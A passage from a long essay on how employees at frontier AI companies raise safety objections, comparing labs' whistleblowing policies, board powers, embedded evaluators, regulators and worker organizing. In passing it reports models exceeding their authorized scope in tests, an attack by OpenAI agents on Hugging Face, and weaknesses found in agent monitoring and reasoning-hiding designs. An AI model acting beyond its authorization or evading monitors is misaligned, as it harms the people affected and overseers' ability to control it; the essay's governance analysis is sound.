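The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, had reviewed OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy on raising concerns and discussed its findings with the company. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the revised policy at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called it the most comprehensive policy that any frontier AI company had published. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when it received the findings.

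AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance because the legal team, whose first duty is to protect the company, had been heavily involved before. It also welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines, but the deadlines don't apply to that category.

The gaps AIWI identified mostly concern standing. An employee who disagrees with the result has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the executives whose decisions it may have to review. It also found no explicit commitment to several SB 53 requirements, such as monthly updates for the person who reported a danger and quarterly summaries for directors. OpenAI may do all of this without having written it into the policy.

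AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce OpenAI's promises in court. Most American technology workers are employed *at will*, so their employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Unless a law protects the tester's report, the tester may have to rely on OpenAI's willingness to observe its own ban on retaliation.

AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower rules, and it made only a preliminary reading of the document, without studying how OpenAI treats people. However, its criticisms are easy to check against the text, which does not provide for an appeal.

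### Anthropic's channel for broken commitments

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Unpublished policies covered other misconduct, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports went to the *responsible scaling officer*, who was in charge of carrying out the framework. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, held the post at the time, and complaints about him went to Anthropic's president.

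In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a revised version of its rules that added ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally helps people who aren't sure they have a case and don't want to accuse anyone yet.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the recipients of reports to include at least one executive who doesn't report to the responsible scaling officer, and a board member if the officer's conduct is at issue. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it confirms and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation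 and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns.

On paper, reports reach Anthropic's directors more reliably than they reach OpenAI's. But the channel covers only breaches of the company's commitments, and Anthropic has weakened some of those. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An employee who thought the protections inadequate could argue that Anthropic was about to break that commitment.

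In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with regular risk reports and public goals that it says are not hard commitments. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Whether or not Anthropic's argument about competitors is right, the change also affects its employees. The hypothetical tester would now mostly be disagreeing with a judgment about risk, which the noncompliance channel isn't designed to handle. She would have a clearer case if the company had skipped a required analysis or misdescribed its safeguards.

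Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Before approving a report, it asks staff for criticism, especially of weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer receive this feedback with the draft, and the board receives it later. A written objection could therefore reach everyone with power over the decision, much as NASA's joint statement puts both sides of a dispute in front of a senior manager. But nobody has to answer the objection, and Anthropic's framework doesn't specify who selects or summarizes the comments.

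The timing may not suit her either, because Risk Reports follow the calendar and a model can come out between two of them. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of its risks, but the request for internal feedback applies only to the Risk Reports. Since July, the requirement to share the fully unredacted report has also covered only 200 employees, whereas Anthropic previously shared it with all staff who had regular clearance. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions. The need for secrecy may justify this in a growing company, but some employees will criticize an argument without seeing all the evidence for it.

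### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Much less is public about the other large laboratories. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, asked developers about their whistleblowing rules. Its results include answers from Google DeepMind and xAI, but none from Meta.

Google DeepMind described the best deadlines of any company in the survey. It said it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee can take the matter higher inside the company and also go to regulators. DeepMind said its rules cover credible safety concerns even when no policy has been broken, including the loss of control over a model, and ban specific forms of retaliation, such as blacklisting and exclusion from meetings.

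If the survey answers are accurate, Google DeepMind's rules are better than OpenAI's in several respects. But the only public document DeepMind cited was Google's general code of conduct, and it keeps its more detailed policies internal. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for laboratories to publish their rules, cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands in which Google ranked among the bottom three. That evaluation wasn't about DeepMind, so it doesn't refute the survey answers, but it is a reason to want to see the internal policies.

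xAI said that it had a non-public policy covering violations of law. It had no specific deadlines, and the policy named no particular forms of retaliation. The tester's concern about a model that exceeds its authority might therefore not qualify, unless she could connect it to a legal requirement. These answers predate SB 53, which turned some safety commitments into legal duties, so xAI's rules may cover more now than they did then.

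Meta had not published a whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, had answered questions about whether they would publish one. It also cited reports that Meta's October 2025 layoffs had fallen heavily on staff who reviewed projects for safety and privacy risks. If so, the company lost some of the people most likely to raise concerns. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent his organization a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign.

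### Who can stop a model

The tester's objection has to reach someone who can stop the release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff with safety expertise examines evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. The tester could use the summary to check whether the group had considered her results.

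The board's Safety and Security Committee, whose members don't run the company, has more power. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee at the same time. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general set the further condition that the committee could halt a release even if the release was within the company's own risk thresholds.

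At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors and whose members own no Anthropic shares. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only when a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway.

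This rule requires outside consent for the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to abuse. The officer and the chief executive decide in all other cases. Under NASA's system, the person who can refuse a waiver has superiors outside the project, whereas the responsible scaling officer is part of Anthropic's management. When a founder holds the post, he has a large interest in the company's success. But a founder is harder to intimidate than most employees, which is one advantage over appointing a junior safety manager.

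The board could tighten or loosen any of these rules, since it approves changes to the framework after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the framework between February and July 2026, and some changes shifted power. In April, for example, the trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

At OpenAI, Compliance reviews any safety concern that an employee escalates to it. Anthropic must investigate when an employee reports a suspected breach. Neither company's published rules put the release on hold during the review. The tester therefore has eight days to persuade someone who can stop the release to do so, and if she fails, the model will go out on schedule.

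### The board that removed Sam Altman

The best-known test of a laboratory's formal powers came at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board then controlled the company and had no duty to maximize investors' profits. On 17 November, four of its six directors, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details.

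Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

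The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and their opponents could defeat them without disputing it. Without staff, the directors would have controlled a company with little left in it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority depended on the employees' ability to leave and take the company's value with them, rather than on superior information.

Helen Toner, who lost her board seat, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman's supporters dispute her account of him. If she is right, the board's oversight was weak long before the vote, because directors can't ask about missing safety checks if they don't know which ones are in place.

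The episode was also the most successful act of employee dissent in the AI industry so far. The staff succeeded by threatening in a letter to resign together, without relying on a hotline or policy. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The letter shows that employees can overturn a decision when nearly all of them agree, but a lone tester who wants to delay a popular release has no such leverage, and her colleagues may have an interest in the release going ahead.

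The case is limited evidence about safety powers. An inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The directors also weakened their position by failing to explain themselves, so a better-prepared board might have won. And delaying one model is much milder than dismissing a popular chief executive. Still, anyone who joins OpenAI's safety committee knows what happened to the directors who last used the board's strongest power against management.

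### Two decisions to wait in 2026

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The hypothetical tester found a similar problem, and in this case the company did hold back the release.

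The public doesn't know who stopped the release. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against it, and Altman may have agreed. The board's committee may have used its veto or threatened to. Or executives may have decided on their own that another incident so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face would be too damaging. Each explanation would imply something different about how much an employee's objection counts at OpenAI.

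At the least, evidence from inside the company appears to have changed a major commercial decision, though that doesn't show that anyone dissented. Outsiders can't tell from the decision whether the people who ran the tests met no resistance or someone had to argue for weeks that the results were real.

Anthropic's decision to delay a model is better documented, but its origins are also unclear. The company's framework sets a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Roughly, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been difficult to define in practice, so an employee who thinks the company has crossed it would be challenging a judgment, not reporting a clear breach.

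METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside challenge published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones.

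At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company would delay *pre-training* its next frontier model by at least six weeks to give engineers time to develop better safeguards. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. OpenAI's leaders said they had taken a similar step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in releasing new advanced models to the public. Anthropic may have done both, but the difference matters because a company can withhold a finished model from the public and still use it internally.

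Anthropic's framework requires a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that its model is safe. Meeting the threshold therefore did not automatically require this delay, and Amodei's announcement shows that a laboratory's leaders can stop a training run when they want to. Employees may have pressed him to do it, and METR's findings may have influenced him, but the order of events doesn't establish either.

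### The case for informal debate

Laboratories have a reasonable argument for relying mainly on conversation. If the tester posts her results in a company chat, the engineer who trained the model could answer within the hour. He might spot a fault in her test, or realize she is right and tell the launch team himself. A Compliance officer would first have to learn what the test measures. OpenAI cites this need for context as its reason for recommending ordinary channels.

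Formal reporting can also do harm. Once someone files a report, colleagues may worry about what they write to each other, and a technical question may become a dispute about who behaved badly. Transformer acknowledges that executives fear making their companies unmanageable. In a laboratory that changes its models every week, staff could file an objection to almost every change.

But speed and expertise don't guarantee a fair hearing. The Challenger teleconference was quick and included experts, yet the managers who wanted to launch also judged the objections. A chat at an AI laboratory has the same weakness if the head of the launch team can read a tester's message, reply "thanks, we looked into this" and go ahead with the launch.

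Informal debate also works better for some people than for others. A senior researcher can message the chief executive, while a contractor may not have access to the right chat. In an anonymous survey of AI company insiders by AIWI, one respondent expected official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedures worked. These remarks are weak evidence of how common the fear is, because AIWI doesn't give the number of respondents and people who distrust their employer are probably more likely to answer. But they suggest that some people stay out of the open discussion that companies regard as their main safeguard.

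The more serious objection is that outsiders can't check it. A laboratory where staff argue freely and one where they have given up can both report that nobody used the hotline. Since the public bears much of the risk, it has a reason to ask for more than the company's assurance. Publishing the rules is a start, but AIWI also wants companies to disclose how many reports they received, what came of them and how many of the people who made them later left. Its comparison of six laboratories found none that disclosed this. Small numbers might reveal who made a report, so a company with only three reports could combine figures from several years or let an outside auditor see the details.

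Conversation and formal procedures can also work together. The tester could still start in the chat. If the answer didn't satisfy her, she could ask to have her objection put in the release file, and the person who approves the model would have to answer it in writing before the release. Most disputes would never get that far. Those that did would require a page of text and perhaps a day's delay, and a board member or auditor could later read both sides. None of the laboratories has published a rule that gives her this right.

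### The laboratories compared

The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies' published rules. Those for Google DeepMind and xAI come from what the two companies told the Future of Life Institute in 2025. SB 53 may give employees in California more than the table lists.

| Laboratory | Channel | Protection | Standing | Decision influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, Compliance or an anonymous line; the board's safety committee only if others escalate the concern | Retaliation banned, except that feedback and performance management don't count | A review and notice when it ends; no promised deadline, reasons or appeal for safety concerns | Can trigger a review, but not a hold |
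| Anthropic | Named or anonymous reports of breaches of its framework, with more than one possible recipient | Retaliation banned for those reports; no contracts that stop people raising safety concerns | An investigation of suspected breaches; feedback on Risk Reports reaches the top, but nobody has to reply | Can trigger an investigation, but not a hold |
| Google DeepMind | Internal policies that cover safety concerns, by its own account | Specific forms of retaliation banned, by its own account | An outcome within 90 days and a right to escalate if it is late, by its own account | No published right to a hold |
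| xAI | A non-public policy for violations of law | No specific forms of retaliation listed | No deadlines | No published right to a hold |
| Meta | No published whistleblowing policy as of January 2026 | Unknown beyond what the law requires | Unknown | No published right to a hold |

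## Taking a concern outside the organization

None of the laboratories' published rules lets an employee hold a release. The hypothetical tester with eight days left may therefore consider telling someone outside, such as a regulator, an independent evaluator or a journalist. Having that option can help her even if she never uses it.

Suppose an employee raises an objection that her manager would need one day to answer carefully in writing. If he ignores her, there is a 10 percent chance that she will go to a regulator. An inquiry would take 40 working days of his team's time if she is right and 5 if she is wrong. Ignoring her would therefore take an expected 4 days if she is right and half a day if she is wrong, so answering saves time on average whenever he thinks she has more than about a one-in-seven chance of being right. If she had nobody outside the organization to go to, ignoring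 her would take none of the team's time until something went wrong.

In this example, the outside route helps strong objections more than weak ones. But the manager could try to frighten her out of using it. If he cuts the chance of a report from 10 to 2 percent, he can expect to lose less than a day by ignoring her, even when she is certainly right. An outside route therefore has little effect in a company that can punish people for using it.

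Lawyers already expect outside reporting channels to affect what companies do internally. When New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report dangers to her office in 2026, a law firm's summary on Mondaq advised companies to train managers not to retaliate and to check that employees could raise concerns effectively inside the company before looking for help elsewhere. The summary is not evidence that any company followed this advice.

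### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization that is getting worse. *Exit* means leaving, as when a customer switches brands or an employee resigns. *Voice* means trying to change the organization. Dissent is a form of voice, and someone who resigns and publicly says why uses both.

An employee's threat to leave gives her objections more weight if her manager believes it, losing her would hurt the organization, and a concession would keep her. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear a bad reputation among their own staff will make it harder to keep and hire talented people.

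Job applicants can have a similar effect. Dario Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this effect but worries that some applicants praise a practice mainly to get hired. Amodei also has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors. Still, his account suggests that companies learn more when applicants explain their refusals.

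Exit weakens voice when it removes the people who would have objected. Hirschman expected those who care most about quality to be among the first to go. Suppose four members of a team each have an independent 50 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous release. The chance that at least one objects is about 94 percent. If three resign, it falls to 50 percent, and managers may notice only that meetings have less conflict. The three who left also stop seeing new test results, so their warnings go out of date.

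Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, citing concerns about how it was governed, according to Scripps News. Leaving let them set the rules at their own company, but they could no longer raise objections from inside OpenAI.

Staying doesn't guarantee influence either. Hirschman wrote about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to know what these officials would say and could discount it in advance.

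### Reporting to a regulator

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the Act. People who use it can stay anonymous while answering the office's follow-up questions. The office can check their reports because the Act lets it demand documents from developers and evaluate models itself.

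New York's attorney general, Letitia James, opened her confidential portal to people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, but her legal powers don't cover all such conduct. According to a summary on Mondaq, she can use a state law on data security, a federal law against hacking and her general authority over violations of law. From 1 January 2027, she can also enforce the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. A tester whose company hides an incident will then have a clear case to report, but a tester who thinks a properly disclosed safety measure is too weak may not.

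Neither office is likely to finish an inquiry within eight days. A report could still help the tester if a call from an official made the company hesitate, but she couldn't count on that.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases of people who reported wrongdoing in 15 industries to learn what an office for AI whistleblowers would need. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. They included only cases from 1970 onwards, and those selected date from 1978 to 2020. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, relying mostly on interviews and press reports.

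At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and the evidence was unclear for another three, so the retaliation rate was between 57 and 67 percent. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half.

Of the 30 people who spoke up, half first reported the problem inside their organization, and at least 83 percent eventually went to an outsider. At least 13 had feared retaliation before they spoke up, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

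The sample has a serious bias, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. Lists of notable whistleblowers mostly contain people whose reports succeeded and attracted attention. An unjust dismissal makes a case more newsworthy, so retaliation may be less common among lesser-known whistleblowers. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative of all whistleblowers, 17 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39 to 73 percent. The study is good evidence that retaliation is common in prominent cases, but the tester can't use it to estimate her own chances.

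Beri and Baker make ten proposals. A government should pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty that results from their report, and set penalties high enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law. It should forbid retaliation and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. The office that receives reports should accept anonymous ones, protect its computers against anyone trying to identify the senders, and have enough staff to examine what it receives. It should also publicize its work, earn the trust of potential whistleblowers, and advise people unsure whether they have grounds to report.

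The first two proposals depend on each other. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. If California did the same with its $1 million fine for catastrophic incidents, the reward would be at most $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. Reporting a dangerous plan that breaks no rule would earn no reward, because there would be no penalty to share.

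Rewards may also attract more weak reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker think false tips do little harm if they rarely lead to a penalty. But somebody has to sort them, and critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 employees to do it. An AI office with a similar backlog might not open the tester's report until after the release.

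### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) argues that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, similar to what employees have. They would check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and study models' *alignment* (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training. An evaluator already working in the building could look at her results the same day. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to a Guardian report that appears in Formosa Deportiva as *We must slow the pace*.

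The promises went well beyond earlier practice. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Reuters reported in October that both companies, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had at first sought significant control over what the new evaluators could publish.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but its managers would have to consider how a harsh report might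 hurt their other business with Anthropic.

The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, is stronger. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (Reuters, carried by NDTV) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticize publicly without revealing what they contain. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the company compared this with banking, where supervisors station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its supervisor.

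OpenAI began later and promised less, agreeing in November to limited pilot projects by four organizations. OpenAI says that its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the agreements fulfil a voluntary accord on outside auditors that AI companies signed at the White House in September. thezvi objects that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

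| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
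| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The restriction on Apollo matters most for dissent. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing gossip, but it might also keep a true warning from becoming public if the warning depends on one employee's word.

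By early November, METR had published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. It had also described a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. METR had done similar reviews and a similar test at Anthropic before September, so these publications don't yet show what permanent access adds.

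The tester could raise her concern with an embedded evaluator from METR, who is well informed and doesn't work for her manager. But METR has no power to delay a release, and the published terms don't oblige it to take up an individual employee's concern. SB 53 doesn't protect her for talking to METR either.

### Resignations and public letters

Some employees go to the public instead. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and explained why in the New York Times. She objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT because she thought it would give OpenAI reasons to manipulate people who had told the chatbot their medical fears and relationship problems. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, published a resignation letter saying "The world is in peril" and suggesting that it was hard to let values govern actions.

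Hitzig's objection was easier to answer than Sharma's because she named a plan, a mechanism and a possible harm. OpenAI could, for example, have promised not to use certain conversations for advertising. Sharma's letter, as Scripps News reports it, didn't identify a decision that Anthropic could reverse. Resigning from a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the person is right.

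On 9 September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". Amodei's essay appeared three days later. Coxon may have influenced the timing of the essay more than he influenced Amodei's views. Amodei gave other reasons, including faster progress since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Altman also said that pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

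A public letter lets people apply pressure without resigning, but its influence is just as hard to measure. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, two months before Amodei published a piece with nearly the same title. He may have taken the phrase or the argument from the letter, or he may have arrived at both independently.

Public pressure probably works best when outsiders can read what is in dispute. Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated privately and that would have stopped American states from regulating much of frontier AI. After the text leaked and critics attacked it, the company said it would rewrite that part, though not as far as Wiblin wanted. Those critics could quote the draft, but if the tester published her doubts about an unreleased model, most readers couldn't check them.

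Speaking publicly can also have serious consequences for people who have left the organization. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality but says that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### The argument for organizing

In November 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that employees of AI companies who worry about safety should organize instead of resigning one by one. It reasoned that a company can easily replace a dozen warehouse workers but not a dozen of its best AI researchers, so it will want to negotiate with the researchers. The staff revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 supports this reasoning, but a disagreement over safety would probably divide the staff.

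The next premise is that employees don't need an officially recognized union. The National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on organizing, protects *concerted activity*, in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. According to the blog, a company can't dismiss people for belonging to such a group, planning demands or striking over those conditions. But it may hire replacements during a strike and keep them afterwards. The Act also excludes supervisors, which could leave out senior researchers who direct other people's work.

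The post then argues that many safety demands, such as those about whistleblower protection, the size of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs, are also about working conditions. There is some precedent for this overlap. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a program that records their computer use to train AI. But the tester couldn't argue that a catastrophe would ruin her working conditions along with everything else. The post concedes that the law would probably count a general danger only if it harmed the workplace more than the rest of the world.

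Employees can still strike over a demand unrelated to working conditions, but they lose their protection against dismissal. According to the blog, this matters little because dismissing dozens of leading researchers would be ruinous and make national news. That may be true of the leading researchers, but a contractor or junior tester who joined them would take a much larger risk.

The blog's boldest premise is that employees can make agreements their employers can't. Competition law restricts deals between companies to slow down, but agreements between groups of workers get less scrutiny. Suppose OpenAI's managers want a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because they expect Anthropic to build one first. Employees at both companies could agree to refuse the work, so that neither company would gain an advantage over the other. According to the blog, this example may be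 on the edge of legality, especially if it looked like a secret deal between the two chief executives. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design.

Finally, the post argues that employees should act soon, because AI may start to replace them as early as 2027. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* makes the same point about employees' leverage. Lovely wrote it in May 2026, after Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionize, a first at a frontier AI company. One employee cited reports that Google was close to a deal with the US defence department. Google did reach that deal, so the vote shows that AI researchers will organize over how others use their models, but not that they can prevent uses they oppose.

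Together, the premises make a good case that organized employees would have more influence than individuals, but not that they would use it for safety. Members might care more about pay, or vote against a delay that reduced the value of their shares. A group might help a lone dissenter most by demanding a procedure, such as a written answer to every serious objection before a release. Her colleagues could support that demand without agreeing with her about the model.

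### Secrets and candour

Companies have good reasons to resist letting employees take concerns outside. Every outsider who learns a frontier laboratory's secrets is another person who could be bribed or hacked. Engineers who expect their messages to reach a regulator or a newspaper may also stop writing down half-formed worries, which are often the first sign of a problem.

The security risk is real. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number for so many companies over two decades, but few of them had secrets as valuable as a frontier laboratory's. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes the attackers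 obtained nothing sensitive.

Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves during an outside review, but they also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. Employees who have given up on their own managers may be more open with an outsider.

One remedy is to limit disclosures to vetted recipients. Homewood and colleagues suggest background checks like those for new employees, secure reading rooms and records of every file a reviewer opens. But if the company does the vetting, it can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it, and a log of opened files may reveal which employee told the reviewer where to look. A government could keep the list of approved recipients instead, but it would have to find people who understand the technology and don't depend on the industry for their next job.

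Another option is to disclose only what the recipient needs. The tester could describe how the model exceeded its authority without revealing how the company built it. This works less well when the danger comes from the secret itself. For example, if a new design might hide a model's reasoning, an evaluator who couldn't see the architecture could test whether the written reasoning was still informative but, if it wasn't, might not be able to find out why.

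Companies can also require employees to raise concerns internally first, which the signatories of the 2024 open letter were willing to do once an adequate anonymous process existed. This gives the company a chance to correct a mistake, or to explain why there isn't one, before anyone outside hears about it. But Astral Codex Ten warns that employees who complain internally and then leak anonymously are easy to identify, and that companies check for people who opened a leaked document unusually often.

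The duty to raise a concern internally first also takes time. If the tester had to wait the 90 days that Google DeepMind allows for a final outcome, the model would have been on sale for 82 days before she could call a regulator. The duty would be more reasonable if it ended as soon as the company answered her or decided to go ahead without answering.

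## Whether dissent systems change decisions and outcomes

Published ratings of AI companies' whistleblowing policies are based mostly on the commitments in those policies, so they are not a reliable guide to whether dissent affects decisions. A company could set up a hotline, ban retaliation, promise written answers and invite outside evaluators in, yet still make the same decisions as before, while a company with none of these measures could have managers who listen well.

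### What would count as evidence

In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), the management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined effectiveness as the extent to which a questionable or wrongful practice ends at least partly because of the whistleblowing and within a reasonable time. The definition doesn't include what happens to the whistleblower, so whistleblowing can be effective even if she loses her job.

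The definition needs adjusting for dissent because it assumes that the practice is wrong, but a manager may be right to overrule an objection. A dissent system works if well-founded objections change decisions in time, and do so more often than weak ones.

The words "at least partly because" are the hardest to apply. Suppose the engineer at the hypothetical chemical plant objects to the relief valve on Monday and the manager postpones the start-up on Tuesday. If the supplier also phoned on Monday with doubts of its own, the manager might have postponed anyway. An objection can also have an effect that goes uncredited, if the manager rejects it on paper but quietly orders the test the engineer asked for. Dated records help, but they can't establish what the manager would have done without the objection.

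Disasters are too rare for researchers to solve this problem in the usual way, by comparing many cases. Suppose one launch in 100 ends in disaster and a dissent system would halve that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 4,700 launches with the system and 4,700 without it, but the space shuttle flew only 135 times. Researchers therefore study things that happen more often, such as reports, lawsuits and managers' reactions to suggestions.

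### Ten reports from two plants

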